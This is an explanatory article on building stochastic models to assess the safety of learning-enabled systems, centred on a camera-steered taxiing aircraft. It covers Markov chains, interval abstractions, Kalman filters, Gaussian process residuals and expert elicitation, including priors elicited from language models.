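# Choosing a stochastic model of a learning-enabled system

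## What is a stochastic model of a learning-enabled system, and why must one be chosen?

A stochastic model is a mathematical description that gives probabilities for what a system does next. Engineers use such models to estimate how likely a machine is to stay safe. They now want the same kind of estimate for learning-enabled systems, which have at least one learning-enabled component, a part (usually a neural network) whose behaviour comes from training data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Engineers usually build a stochastic model from a full mathematical account of how the system behaves. For learning-enabled systems that account is often missing, so they have to build the model from something else, and there is more than one way to do this.

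### An aircraft that taxies by camera

Several research groups work with the same example, an aircraft that steers itself along a runway or taxiway. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes a version in which a camera on the wing, pointing towards the nose, films the runway. A neural network with about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters estimates the cross-track error and the heading error from each colour image of 360 by 200 pixels. The cross-track error is the sideways distance from the centreline to the nose wheel, with a sign for left or right. The heading error is the angle between the direction in which the aircraft points and the direction of the runway. A conventional controller converts these estimates into steering commands, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next image from a slightly different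 place.

This is a loop, so the network's errors affect its later inputs. If the network estimates that the aircraft is a metre further left than it is, the controller steers right, and the next image is taken from a position that the error partly caused. Testing the network on stored images does not show how such errors affect the aircraft's path. Asaadi and colleagues note that the aircraft can exceed its sideways limit even when the network estimates its position accurately, which is a good reason to model the whole system and not just the network.

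### The part that nobody can write down

A formal system description states mathematically how a system behaves, in enough detail to derive a model from it. It is easy to confuse with a formal specification, which *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defines as a precise mathematical statement of what the system should do. For taxiing, the description is harder to write than the specification, which is simply to stay on the runway.

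Part of the loop is simple. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, modeled the motion of a Cessna taxiing at 5 m/s with two equations, one for its sideways position and one for its heading. Their steering rule is a weighted sum of the network's estimates of those two quantities. These three equations determine where the aircraft goes next once the network's output is known.

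The network's parameters are on file, and a computer can calculate its output for any given image, but there is no formula for the images themselves. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* that many different images correspond to the same position, because light, weather and camera faults vary. A complete description would have to state which images can occur and how often. For Katz and colleagues, this would have meant defining every image that looks like a runway. Even after they shrank each picture to 8 by 16 grey pixels, the network's input had 128 dimensions, compared with two for position and heading.

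The problem extends beyond runways to perception systems in general. *CAMUS* (2019), a proposal for bringing simulators into verification, points out that every grid of pixel values is technically an image, but few of them make sense, and nobody can describe which ones. *VERIFAI* (2019), a toolkit for analysing AI-based systems, calls writing a formal specification for a perception component "extremely difficult, if not impossible", and instead checks the whole loop against a system-level requirement. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) still starts from the premise that a camera has no closed-form description, meaning no formula that one could write out and evaluate, and uses a trained image generator in its place.

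Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, caution that the errors of neural perception need not follow a simple distribution, so a camera and its network may not behave like an ordinary sensor with bell-shaped noise. The modeler must either find out what distribution the errors follow or choose a model that does not depend on it.

### Properties, measures and a small Markov chain

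An assurance property is a statement about the system that one wants to be confident of. Asaadi and colleagues give two for taxiing. That the aircraft stays within 2 m of the centreline is a matter of reliability, and that it does not veer off the runway is a matter of safety. An assurance measure is the probability, computed from a model, that such a property holds. (If the property already contains a probability, such as "leaves the runway in fewer than one run in a thousand", the measure can only be 1 or 0.)

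The simplest model that yields an assurance measure is a Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state. In an invented example, the aircraft is near the centre, off centre, or off the runway. When near the centre, it stays there with probability 0.9 and moves off centre with probability 0.1. When off centre, it returns to near the centre with probability 0.6, stays off centre with probability 0.35, and leaves the runway with probability 0.05. Once off the runway, it stays there. If the aircraft starts near the centre, the probabilities develop as follows.

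| Step | Near centre | Off centre | Off the runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.125 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.858 | 0.13075 | 0.01125 |

The aircraft cannot leave the runway in the first step. It leaves in the second step if it goes off centre and then off the edge, which has probability 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. After two steps it is off centre with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.125, so it leaves in the third step with probability 0.125 × 0.05 = 0.00625. The probability of leaving the runway within three steps is therefore 0.005 + 0.00625 = 0.01125, and the assurance measure for "stays on the runway for three steps" is 1 − 0.01125 = 0.98875.

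That risk is small, but over 100 steps the same chain gives a chance of about 0.49 of leaving the runway. The result is also sensitive to probabilities that are hard to know. Raising the 0.05 to 0.10 and lowering the probability of staying off centre from 0.35 to 0.30 increases the three-step risk from 0.01125 to 0.022.

The chain's structure also matters. It has no memory, so an aircraft that is off centre and drifting outwards gets the same 0.05 as one that is already on its way back. A modeller can fix this by adding heading error to the state, but the model then has more states and more probabilities to find.

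### When the true position is hidden

The chain above treats the aircraft's position as known, but on a real runway the system has only the image and the network's estimates. A hidden Markov model covers this case because it is a Markov chain whose state can be seen only through noisy observations.

Working with hidden states requires a prior and a posterior, the probability distributions for an unknown quantity before and after taking the data into account. Suppose the aircraft started near the centre one step ago, so the prior is 0.9 for near the centre and 0.1 for off centre. The network now reports "off centre", which it does 80% of the time when the aircraft is off centre and 5% of the time when it is near the centre (again, invented figures). Multiplying each prior probability by the chance of the report gives 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for off centre and 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 for near the centre.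 Dividing 0.08 by the total, 0.125, gives a posterior of 0.64 that the aircraft is off centre. The chance of leaving the runway in the next step is then 0.64 × 0.05 = 0.032, compared with 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 without the report.

A hidden Markov model can represent how the aircraft's position affects the report, but not how the report, which is used to steer the aircraft, affects its next position. A dynamic Bayesian network can represent both. It is a graph of variables, repeated at each time step, with arrows showing which variables directly influence which, so a modeller can draw an arrow from the last report to the present position. Asaadi and colleagues built a model of this kind for their aircraft.

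### Credible and confidence intervals

In a real model, the 0.05 would be an estimate from limited data, so anyone who reports a risk computed from it should give a range. Two kinds of range are in use, with different meanings.

A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior distribution, so if one accepts the prior and the model, the unknown quantity lies in that interval with probability 95%. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, over many repeated samples, produces intervals containing the true value 95% of the time. The 95% describes the procedure, though people often misread it as the probability that the one interval in hand contains the true value.

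Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, show how much the two can differ. A submersible 10 m long is lost under water, with a rescue hatch at its midpoint. Two bubbles rise from random points along its length. If they surface 9 m apart, they must have come from near the two ends, and the hatch lies within half a metre of the point midway between them. Three of the four 50% procedures compared in the paper then give intervals covering that whole range, so these "50%" intervals are certain to contain the hatch. If the bubbles surface half a metre apart, the intervals from two of the same procedures contain the hatch only about 5% of the time. The Bayesian interval contains it 50% of the time in either case, given a prior that treats all locations as equally likely. The two kinds of interval often nearly coincide when data are plentiful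 and the prior is mild, but data on rare events such as runway departures are seldom plentiful.

Both kinds appear in work on learning-enabled systems. Păsăreanu and colleagues put confidence intervals around the probability that their aircraft stays safe. Asaadi and colleagues prefer credible intervals because these match what people mean when they say they are confident in a safety argument. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) use both in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*. They make a confidence statement about the data they used to build their model, and compute a posterior probability that a new environment falls within the range the model allows for. Their guarantee is therefore that the model covers the new environment with some stated probability and that, if it does, the system is safe with at least some other stated probability.

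### Three sources, and no general rule

Asaadi and colleagues name three sources for the numbers and arrows in a real model. An engineer can transform a formal system description into a model, which for a vehicle largely means starting from its equations of motion. An engineer can also ask domain experts, such as pilots, how they expect the system to behave, or fit the model statistically to traces, which are time-ordered records of single runs in a simulator or in the field. These sources can be used in any combination.

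The 0.05 in the invented chain could be estimated in three ways. With the equations, one could start the aircraft at many off-centre positions and headings, apply the steering rule and calculate how often it ends up off the runway, but this requires an assumption about the network's errors. A pilot might judge that an aircraft in that position stays on the runway nineteen times out of twenty. With traces, if 1,000 recorded steps began off centre and 50 of them ended off the runway, the estimate is 0.05. The three estimates might not agree.

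Asaadi and colleagues say there is "not a generic answer" to which kind of model to select. A formal description is often unavailable for a learning-enabled system, so they relied on expert elicitation and statistics, with Bayesian models where possible. They also allowed other models, such as Markov chains, and data computed from the equations of motion, so their choice was a mixture from the start. Other groups made different choices for much the same taxiing problem. Păsăreanu and colleagues built a Markov chain in which measured error rates replace the camera and the neural network, while Katz and colleagues trained a second neural network to generate runway images.

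The choice matters because any guarantee is about the model. Akinwande and colleagues write that the guarantee applies to the real aircraft only to the extent that the model is faithful.

### Before deployment and during operation

Whether a model is good also depends on when people use it. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2019) names two purposes for such figures: approval before operation, for instance by a regulator, and reducing hazards while the system is running. The invented chain has already produced a figure for each purpose. The 0.01125 is a forecast made before any run, and the 0.032 is a warning about one aircraft after a particular report.

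Before deployment, the engineer wants a probability that covers a whole class of future runs. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a model checker, a program that computes such probabilities from a Markov model, to find the chance that the aircraft ever strays more than 8 m from the centreline or turns more than 35 degrees away from it. Because this analysis is done before deployment, it can take hours. The model can include the aircraft's true position explicitly, since the analysis covers all the positions that might arise. But the model must also cover the conditions that the aircraft will meet. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that their test images represent those conditions and that the conditions do not change over time. These are strong assumptions for an aircraft that will operate in more than one season, and the researchers leave relaxing them to future work.

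During operation, the model has to predict what this aircraft will do in the next few seconds, early enough for the prediction to be acted on. It must infer the aircraft's true position from the available images and estimates. In the 2020 taxiing work, Asaadi and colleagues converted the assurance measure into one of three commands: stop, slow down or continue. They distinguish this measure from an ordinary runtime monitor, which checks a property against current values. The assurance measure expresses confidence in the property, combines several sources of information (including monitors) and is forward-looking.

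Scarbro and Mangal give the model a larger role, using it in a shield that filters the controller's proposed actions. After every observation, the shield updates a set of beliefs about the true state. It allows an action only if the action is acceptable with at least a chosen probability under every belief in the set. Speed limits this approach. The version with a full guarantee was workable on their smaller models but did not scale to the largest. A version that relies on sampling needs less computation and scaled further, but without the same guarantee.

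A model that overstates risk also does more harm in operation than before deployment. Before deployment, it leads to more analysis, or perhaps to a refusal that better data could reverse. On the runway, it makes the aircraft stop repeatedly and unnecessarily. Asaadi and colleagues set their threshold for stopping based partly on their industrial partners' judgement of the trade-off between safety and unnecessary stops.

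## What can the equations of motion supply?

The equations of motion give an aircraft's next position and heading from the present ones and the steering command. They leave out gusts, tyre slip and bumps in the tarmac, so an engineer who wants probabilities adds a random term for these:

next state = f(state, control) + noise

Here f stands for the equations of motion, and the engineer must assume or measure the distribution of the noise. The equations and the noise together are already a stochastic model, but position and heading vary continuously, while a Markov chain like the one in the invented example needs a finite list of states.

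### From an equation to a transition matrix

In one time step, the aircraft's sideways position changes by its speed times the length of the step times the sine of the heading error. Asaadi and colleagues used a step of 0.33 s for their forecasts. In that time, an aircraft moving at 5 m/s and pointing 3 degrees away from the centreline drifts outwards by 5 × 0.33 × sin 3° = 0.086 m. If it starts 1.8 m from the centreline, and the noise is bell-shaped with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2 m (an invented figure), it will be 1.886 m from the centreline on average after one step.

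The engineer next divides the range of positions into cells. Asaadi and colleagues used nine, with edges at 0.28, 0.85, 1.43 and 2 m on each side of the centreline. They needed an edge at 2 m because their assurance property changes from true to false there. *Formal verification of unknown dynamical systems via Gaussian process regression* (Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues, 2022) generalises this by requiring that no cell straddle the boundary of a region named in the property. It also adds a single state for everything outside the area under study and allows no return from it, as with "off the runway" in the invented chain.

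The probability of landing in a cell is the area under the noise distribution's bell curve between the cell's edges. The curve is centred on 1.886 m. The 2 m line is 0.114 m further out, or 0.57 standard deviations, and the area beyond it is about 0.29. About 0.70 lies between 1.43 and 2 m, and the remaining 0.01 lies in the next cell inwards. These numbers would form one row of a transition matrix, a table with a row for each present cell and a column for each next cell. Applying the matrix repeatedly gives the probabilities several steps ahead.

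Noise that is not bell-shaped takes more work to handle. *Formal Abstraction of General Stochastic Systems via Noise Partitioning* (2023) also divides the range of the noise into pieces, finds where each piece could take the system, and adds up the probabilities of the pieces to bound the probability of each transition.

### Why a cell needs an interval

The row above is for an aircraft at exactly 1.8 m, but the matrix has only one row for the whole cell from 1.43 to 2 m. The chance of passing 2 m in the next step varies widely within that cell.

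| Present distance from centreline | Chance of passing 2 m in one step |
|---|---|
| 1.43 m | 0.008 |
| 1.6 m | 0.06 |
| 1.715 m (middle of the cell) | 0.16 |
| 1.8 m | 0.29 |
| 1.9 m | 0.47 |
| 2 m | 0.67 |

Using the middle of the cell to represent the whole cell gives 0.16. *Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* (2026) takes this approach and warns that the real system may not achieve the probability computed from the grid. Averaging over the cell as if every position were equally likely gives 0.23, but the aircraft's likely position depends on how it got there. An aircraft that has just drifted in from the neighbouring cell is probably near 1.43 m, and one that has been drifting outwards for several steps is probably near 2 m. The next cell therefore depends on the aircraft's history as well as its present cell, so the sequence of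 cells is not a Markov chain even though the underlying motion is Markov. *Estimation of the infinitesimal generator by square-root approximation* (2017) describes this loss of the Markov property for discretised dynamics in general.

The safe choice is to keep the whole range of probabilities in a cell. Jackson and colleagues set the lower bound of each transition at or below the smallest probability in the cell, and the upper bound at or above the largest. This produces an interval Markov model, in which each transition probability is known only to lie within stated bounds. For the outer cell, the entry for passing 2 m becomes the interval from 0.008 to 0.67. A model checker then computes the best and worst results that the intervals permit, and the true probability lies between them if the equations and the assumed noise are right.

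The interval model can overstate the chance that the aircraft crosses the line. Suppose the aircraft starts at 2 m and keeps its heading error of 3 degrees. The model allows a 0.67 chance of crossing in the first step and, if the aircraft has not crossed, another 0.67 chance in the second, for a total of 0.89. The actual two-step chance is about 0.81, because an aircraft that did not cross in the first step is somewhere inside the line when the second begins.

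Leaving the intervals out can be worse. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, tested this on a simulated car that brakes for an obstacle. The car's chance of detecting the obstacle rises smoothly as it approaches, so this chance varies within a cell, as the crossing risk does. They compared intervals that allowed only for limited data with intervals also widened for the variation inside each cell. For a car starting 50 m away at 20 m/s, the unwidened intervals led to a range that contained the observed safety probability only when the cells were very small. The widened intervals led to a range that contained it at every cell width tested. The test favoured the widened intervals, though, because the researchers estimated the variation with a logistic curve and the simulated detector followed a logistic curve exactly.

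### The cost of finer cells

Smaller cells give narrower intervals. If the outer cell ran only from 1.9 to 2 m, its interval would be 0.47 to 0.67. But covering the 4 m between the two limits takes 40 cells of 10 cm, and the heading has to be divided into cells too. With 40 cells for each, there are 1,600 states. Adding speed and rate of turn, also with 40 cells each, brings the total to 2.56 million states, and the matrix then has about 6.5 trillion entries, though most are zero.

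Jackson and colleagues measured how computing time grows with the number of states in the model. For a system with two state variables, a model with 65 states took about 16 seconds from start to finish, and one with 1,601 states took about eight minutes. For another two-variable system, a model with 16,384 states took 91.2 hours. They had to learn the dynamics from data and spent most of the time bounding the learned function over each cell. Explicit equations should therefore reduce the computing time, but the number of cells would be the same.

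*Efficiency through Uncertainty* (2019) suggests limiting the number of grid cells by using smaller ones only near the boundary, which suits taxiing because the risk changes fastest there. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) stores a separate table for each state variable instead of one for all their combinations. This used up to 23 times less memory than a leading conventional method and raised the guaranteed probability of success by up to 25 percentage points. The method assumes that, given the current state and action, chance affects each variable independently. A gust that pushes an aircraft sideways and turns it at the same time would violate this assumption.

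### Carrying uncertainty forward without cells

Monte Carlo simulation avoids the grid. The engineer randomly draws a starting state and the noise at each step, runs the equations forward, records whether the aircraft passed 2 m, and repeats. The fraction of runs that passed estimates the risk. If the true risk is p, the standard error after n runs is √(p(1 − p)/n), so 10,000 runs estimate a risk of 0.01 with a standard error of 0.001. The method's main advantage over a grid is that this error does not depend on the number of state variables. The method is weak on rare events, since estimating a risk of one in a million with a standard error of 10% of that value takes about 100 million runs. The estimate also holds only for the distribution of starting states that the engineer chose, whereas an interval model covers every start within a cell.

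Polynomial chaos needs far fewer runs when only a few quantities are uncertain. Suppose the heading error is constant but uncertain, equal to 3 + ξ degrees, where ξ is a standard normal variable. The method approximates the result by a polynomial in ξ and finds the coefficients from runs at a few well-chosen values of ξ. The drift over six steps is about 0.52 + 0.17ξ metres, with negligible higher-order terms, so its mean is about 0.52 m and its standard deviation about 0.17 m.

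The method needs a separate variable for each independent source of uncertainty, and the number of polynomial terms grows quickly with the number of variables. A cubic polynomial has 120 terms in seven variables and 182,104 in 101. Noise that changes independently at every step, such as gusts, adds a variable each time, so the method is better suited to a few fixed unknowns, such as the aircraft's mass. It also has difficulty with controllers that switch abruptly, because low-degree polynomials fit jumps badly. Asaadi and colleagues mention this kind of calculation as a way to obtain the probabilities in their dynamic Bayesian network, but they did not use it.

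### What a Kalman filter assumes

Engineers have long used Kalman filters to combine equations of motion with sensor readings while a system is operating. The filter keeps a best estimate of the system's state and the variance of that estimate. At each step, it uses the equations to predict the next state, then shifts the prediction towards the new sensor reading. The shift is larger when the sensor is more precise relative to the prediction.

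The standard filter assumes that the equations are linear and that the noise is normally distributed, independent from step to step, and of known variance. Asaadi and colleagues point out that the filter is a special case of a dynamic Bayesian network, and they highlight its assumptions that sensor errors average zero and that the uncertainty is the same for every reading.

A neural network can break both. In the aircraft example, the predicted position is 1.886 m, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. Suppose the network's estimate is 1.5 m, and the engineer has set the filter to assume that the network's errors also have a standard deviation of 0.2 m. The filter weights the two equally and gives a position of 1.693 m, with a standard deviation of 0.14 m and a chance of about 0.015 that the aircraft is beyond 2 m. But suppose that in this lighting the network places the aircraft 0.4 m too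 close to the centreline on average. With that bias corrected, the network's estimate would have been 1.9 m and the chance 0.22, fifteen times as high.

More readings do not help. In this example the filter's stated standard deviation settles at about 0.16 m, while its average error approaches the full 0.4 m. The filter treats the errors in the readings as independent, but all the readings share the same error.

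There is some evidence that real networks behave like this. Asaadi and colleagues used a flight simulator to test a network trained on clear-weather images under overcast conditions at 12:15 pm. When the aircraft was beyond the 2 m limit, the network's estimate was also beyond it in only 1% of cases. If the errors had been symmetrical around zero, that share would have been at least half. For a second network, tested in three morning environments, the share was between 85% and 95%, so no single error variance would have fitted both networks in all conditions.

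An engineer can add the bias to the filter's state as another unknown, or vary the assumed sensor variance with the weather. Both fixes require knowing how the network errs, which the equations of motion do not describe.

### Equations with a fitted correction

Equations can also be partly wrong in a regular way. The usual remedy is to keep them and fit a correction, called a residual:

next state = f(state, control) + residual(state, control) + noise

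Each recorded step gives one noisy value of the residual, the difference between where the vehicle went and where the equations predicted it would go. *Task-Oriented Active Learning of Residual Dynamics for Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026) lists tyre grip, aerodynamic disturbances and the forces of water on a hull as effects that the residual typically contains.

Engineers often fit the residual by Gaussian process regression. The method starts from a prior over smooth functions and updates it with the recorded values, so it gives an estimate and a standard deviation at every state. *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (2026) notes that this uncertainty is small near the data and grows where data are scarce.

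Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, used a fitted residual to bound the path of a simulated car during an evasive lane change. Their crude equations covered only how acceleration changes the speed. The model learned how heading and steering angle move the car from 45 noise-free points on an even grid of those two angles. The researchers then drew whole functions at random from the posterior and simulated the manoeuvre with each, over 51 steps of 60 ms. They proved that, with enough draws, at least one function is within a known distance of the truth everywhere, with a chosen probability (here 99%). The real path therefore lies within a margin of at least one simulated path, with at least that probability. The margin shrank as the number of draws rose from 200 to 20,000 and then 20 million.

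They compared this with an older method that assumes the worst possible error at each step. Its bounds grew exponentially. They were extremely wide for a forecast of 14 steps and too large to compute for longer ones. The older method does not use the fact that the residual is one fixed function. If the equations put the car slightly too far left at a given heading and steering angle, they will do so every time the car has that heading and steering angle.

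The result is encouraging, but the test conditions were favourable. The "unknown" part was a textbook formula that the researchers had withheld, the data contained no noise, and the simulated car had almost no noise. The proof also requires a known limit on how irregular the residual can be, which is hard to establish for a real tyre on wet tarmac. In a second test, with a pendulum, one round of the control calculation took about 105 ms, about seven times the simulated time step of 15 ms.

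### What physics does well, and where it stops

The equations of motion can predict behavior at taxi speeds that have not been tested, provided the noise stays the same. When the speed increases from 5 to 10 m/s, the outward drift in one step doubles to 0.173 m, and the chance of passing 2 m from 1.8 m rises from 0.29 to 0.45. A model fitted only to runs at 5 m/s provides no basis for this prediction.

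The equations also let an engineer make better use of data. Subtracting the predicted position from the recorded one gives a sample of the noise. If the noise is the same everywhere, 1,000 recorded steps give 1,000 samples that can be used for every cell. Without equations, the same steps spread over nine cells give about 111 per cell. For systems with known linear dynamics, *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses the equations to determine which transitions can occur and data to determine how probable they are. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) objects to methods that need noise samples, because one cannot realistically obtain them when the dynamics are unknown.

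Finally, anyone can read the assumptions and dispute them. A pilot can say that 0.2 m of noise is too little in a crosswind, which is more useful than debating an entry in a fitted matrix. Readable assumptions can still be wrong. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) proves a car controller safe for arbitrary parameter values, but it also reports a significant gap between its formal model and the simulator supplied for the case study, and warns that such a gap can produce unsafe behaviour.

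The more basic limit is that the equations of motion don't supply the control term in f(state, control). The worked example took a heading error of 3 degrees as given, but on the aircraft the heading depends on earlier steering commands, which depend on the network's reports, and there is no equation for those reports. Cleaveland and colleagues describe modelling control and dynamics as well understood, but a provably cautious model of camera-based perception as an open question.

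## What can domain experts supply, and how should data revise it?

An engineer who has the equations of motion still needs to know how often the network makes errors, in which conditions, and how large an error must be to matter. Domain experts can supply some of this. Pilots know how an aircraft handles on a wet runway, and test engineers may have watched several networks misjudge a centreline. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (Bedford, Quigley and Walls, 2006) reviews how engineers use such knowledge to forecast the reliability of systems that do not exist yet. Bedford, Quigley and Walls argue that experts have a larger role in design than in conventional risk assessment, because someone first has to work out what could go wrong.

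### What to ask

Experts can help decide which variables the model should include. In a failure mode and effects analysis, engineers go through a system part by part and ask how each part could fail and what would follow. For the camera, they might list low sun, a dirty lens and worn paint on the centreline. A fault tree starts from the accident, such as the aircraft leaving the runway, and works back to its causes. Bedford and colleagues note that a fault tree can represent a failure with more than one cause, which the part-by-part analysis cannot.

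Experts can also say what influences what. Rain, for example, blurs the images and makes the tyres slip. A model with an arrow from rain to the images but none to the tyres treats steering errors and skids as independent, so it understates the risk on wet days.

Someone has to decide how far from the centreline is too far, because no amount of data can determine it. For taxiing, pilots chose the 2 m limit.

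Probabilities are harder for experts to supply. Bedford and colleagues report a long-standing argument that analysts should ask experts only about things the experts could observe. Few people have a feel for the standard deviation of a noise term. It is easier to answer, "Of the next 100 images taken under cloud, how many will give an estimate more than half a metre out?" The analyst then works out which parameters fit the answer. In the examples below, a misreading is an estimate more than half a metre out.

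### From a judgement to a distribution

According to the psychological research that Bedford and colleagues cite, people do not give accurate probabilities when simply asked for a number. A network's designer has an interest in a low error rate, which may bias their estimate. An expert who starts from the previous network's error rate may not adjust it enough, and a memorable accident makes similar accidents seem more likely than they are.

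Two established procedures are meant to limit such errors. The Sheffield framework, developed by the statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, relies on discussion among the experts, while the risk analyst Roger Cooke's method uses test questions. Oakley's *Expert elicitation* describes the task as building a full distribution from a few simple judgements while helping the expert avoid over- or underconfidence. An elicitation for the misreading rate might run as follows.

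1. The experts train. O'Hagan, in *SHELF*, describes an online course in which experts learn to make probability judgements before they come to the workshop.
2. Each expert privately writes down three values for the misreading rate. Suppose one of them writes 1%, 4% and 12%. This means a 5% chance that the rate is below 1%, an even chance that it is below 4%, and a 5% chance that it is above 12%.
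3. The analyst turns several judgements into one. In the Sheffield framework, the experts explain their values to each other and, with a facilitator's help, agree on what an impartial observer of the discussion would believe. In Cooke's method they need not agree. Each expert also answers a dozen or so seed questions from the same field, to which the analyst knows or will learn the true answers, and the experts who do better on these get more weight.
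4. The analyst fits a distribution. If the group ends up with 1%, 4% and 12%, a beta distribution, which suits proportions, will do. The one written Beta(2, 38) has its 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles at 0.9%, 4.3% and 11.6%.
5. The analyst tells the experts what the fitted distribution implies, for example an average misreading rate of 5%, and they change their values if that looks wrong.

Cooke's method scores each expert on statistical accuracy and informativeness. Statistical accuracy is high when the true answers fall outside the expert's ranges about as often as they should. If the true answer lies outside an expert's 90% range on five questions out of ten, the expert is probably overconfident, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly in only about one in 600 sets of ten questions. Informativeness is high when the ranges are narrow. The method multiplies the two scores, so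 an expert gains little from giving ranges too wide to be useful.

Averaging experts' probability distributions gives a different result from averaging their percentiles. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the end points gives 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either range and overlaps neither. Averaging the probabilities spreads the result between 0 and 11, so the disagreement stays visible.

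### How good are experts at judging uncertainty?

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi collected 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 seed questions from their own fields. To test weighting on new questions, they computed weights from the experts' performance on 80% of the questions in each study and scored the combined judgement on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies because they produced narrower ranges. On statistical accuracy alone, equal weights did slightly better, with a mean score of 0.54 against 0.43, where a perfectly accurate assessor would average 0.5.

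Asking experts for ranges also improved the best guesses. Averaging the experts' medians typically gave an error 1.46 times that of combining their distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times that of combining them with performance weights. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The correct number was 200. The average of their medians was 533, while the medians of the combined distributions were close to 200. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, suggests that simple averages do badly because the errors of expert point forecasts appear to have very fat tails. An average of such values may never converge, however many experts contribute.

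Some experts are consistently better than others. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the members of each panel, and the shuffled panels did not reproduce the differences in performance found in the real ones. Cooke wrote in the magazine Resources that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status, so reputation is little help in finding the better experts.

This is a lot of evidence for testing experts, although Cooke is assessing his own method. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, compared the Sheffield framework, Cooke's method and equal weights on a clinical trial. All three did better than the individual experts, and the Sheffield framework did best. The comparison used a single elicitation, so it does not show which procedure is better in general. The choice may depend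 on whether suitable seed questions exist. For a taxiing network, an engineer could make some by holding back the results of earlier tests and asking the experts to predict them.

### Asking a language model instead

Because experts' time is expensive, several groups have asked large language models for priors instead. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (Riegler, Hellton and colleagues, 2025) asked three models about risk factors for heart disease and ingredients that affect the strength of concrete. The models gave the right direction for every effect, but many of the priors were too narrow and conflicted with the data. For heart disease, each model proposed a narrower and a wider set of priors and assigned more confidence to the narrower set, which matched the data less well for two of the three models.

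In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) measured the overconfidence by asking eleven LLMs for 95% intervals on 400 questions about health, personality and jobs. The intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings, and more reasoning effort did not consistently improve this. On percentages from a US health survey, the median estimate was 18% when the true median was 40.3%. Underestimating misreading rates in a similar way would be dangerous. Hobor and colleagues then widened the intervals according to each model's errors on questions with known answers, similar to the use of seed questions, and this brought coverage close to 95% in most cases.

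*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) found a language model's prior about as informative as five samples from the population in question. Starting from that prior still usually gave a more accurate posterior than starting from an uninformative one. But five labelled test images cost very little, so the benefit for a taxiing network would be small.

Asking more language models does not help much either. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) found that errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, rephrased questions and models from two companies. Averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one answer. On 18 further problems, the language-model priors helped on six and did harm on four. Without the variables' names, the models returned priors centred at or near zero, so any benefit depended on what they had learned about the named variables.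 There is no literature on a newly trained network for a language model to have learned from.

### Updating the expert's estimate

Beta(2, 38) is equivalent to 2 misreadings in 40 imagined observations. Each real misreading adds one to the first number, and each acceptable reading adds one to the second. After k misreadings in n trials, the posterior mean is therefore

(2 + k) / (40 + n)

If the network misreads 8 of 20 test images, the posterior is Beta(10, 50), with a mean of 10/60 = 0.167. This mean is a weighted average of the expert's 0.05 and the observed 0.40, with weights of 40/60 and 20/60. After 800 misreadings in 2,000 trials, the posterior mean is 802/2,040 = 0.393, and the expert's estimate has little effect on it.

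The posterior mean of 0.167 matches neither the expert's estimate of 0.05 nor the observed rate of 0.40, and its 95% credible interval, about 0.08 to 0.27, excludes both. Statisticians call this prior-data conflict. An engineer can detect it before updating by checking how surprising the data would be if the prior were right. Under Beta(2, 38), the chance of 8 or more misreadings in 20 images is about 0.0004.

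The expert may be wrong, or may have had clear weather in mind. The 20 images may also all come from one foggy morning, in which case they provide little evidence about other mornings. Bayes' rule gives 0.167 in all these cases, so the engineer should find out which one applies before using the number.

A conflict between the prior and new data distorts the estimate more when the prior comes from a large body of old data. Suppose the previous network misread 100 of 2,000 images, and the engineer uses this record as the prior for its successor. If the new network misreads 8 of 20 images, the posterior mean rises only from 0.05 to 0.053. Even 800 misreadings in 2,000 images would raise it only to 0.225. Bedford and colleagues warn that the more data engineers have on the old system, the more slowly the estimate for the new one adjusts. They prefer to ask experts how much the redesign is likely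 to have changed the system's reliability.

They also suggest asking the experts again after testing. If the experts' new answer differs from the calculated posterior, the experts may be inconsistent, or they may have noticed something in the results that the model has no variable for.

### Priors that allow for disagreement

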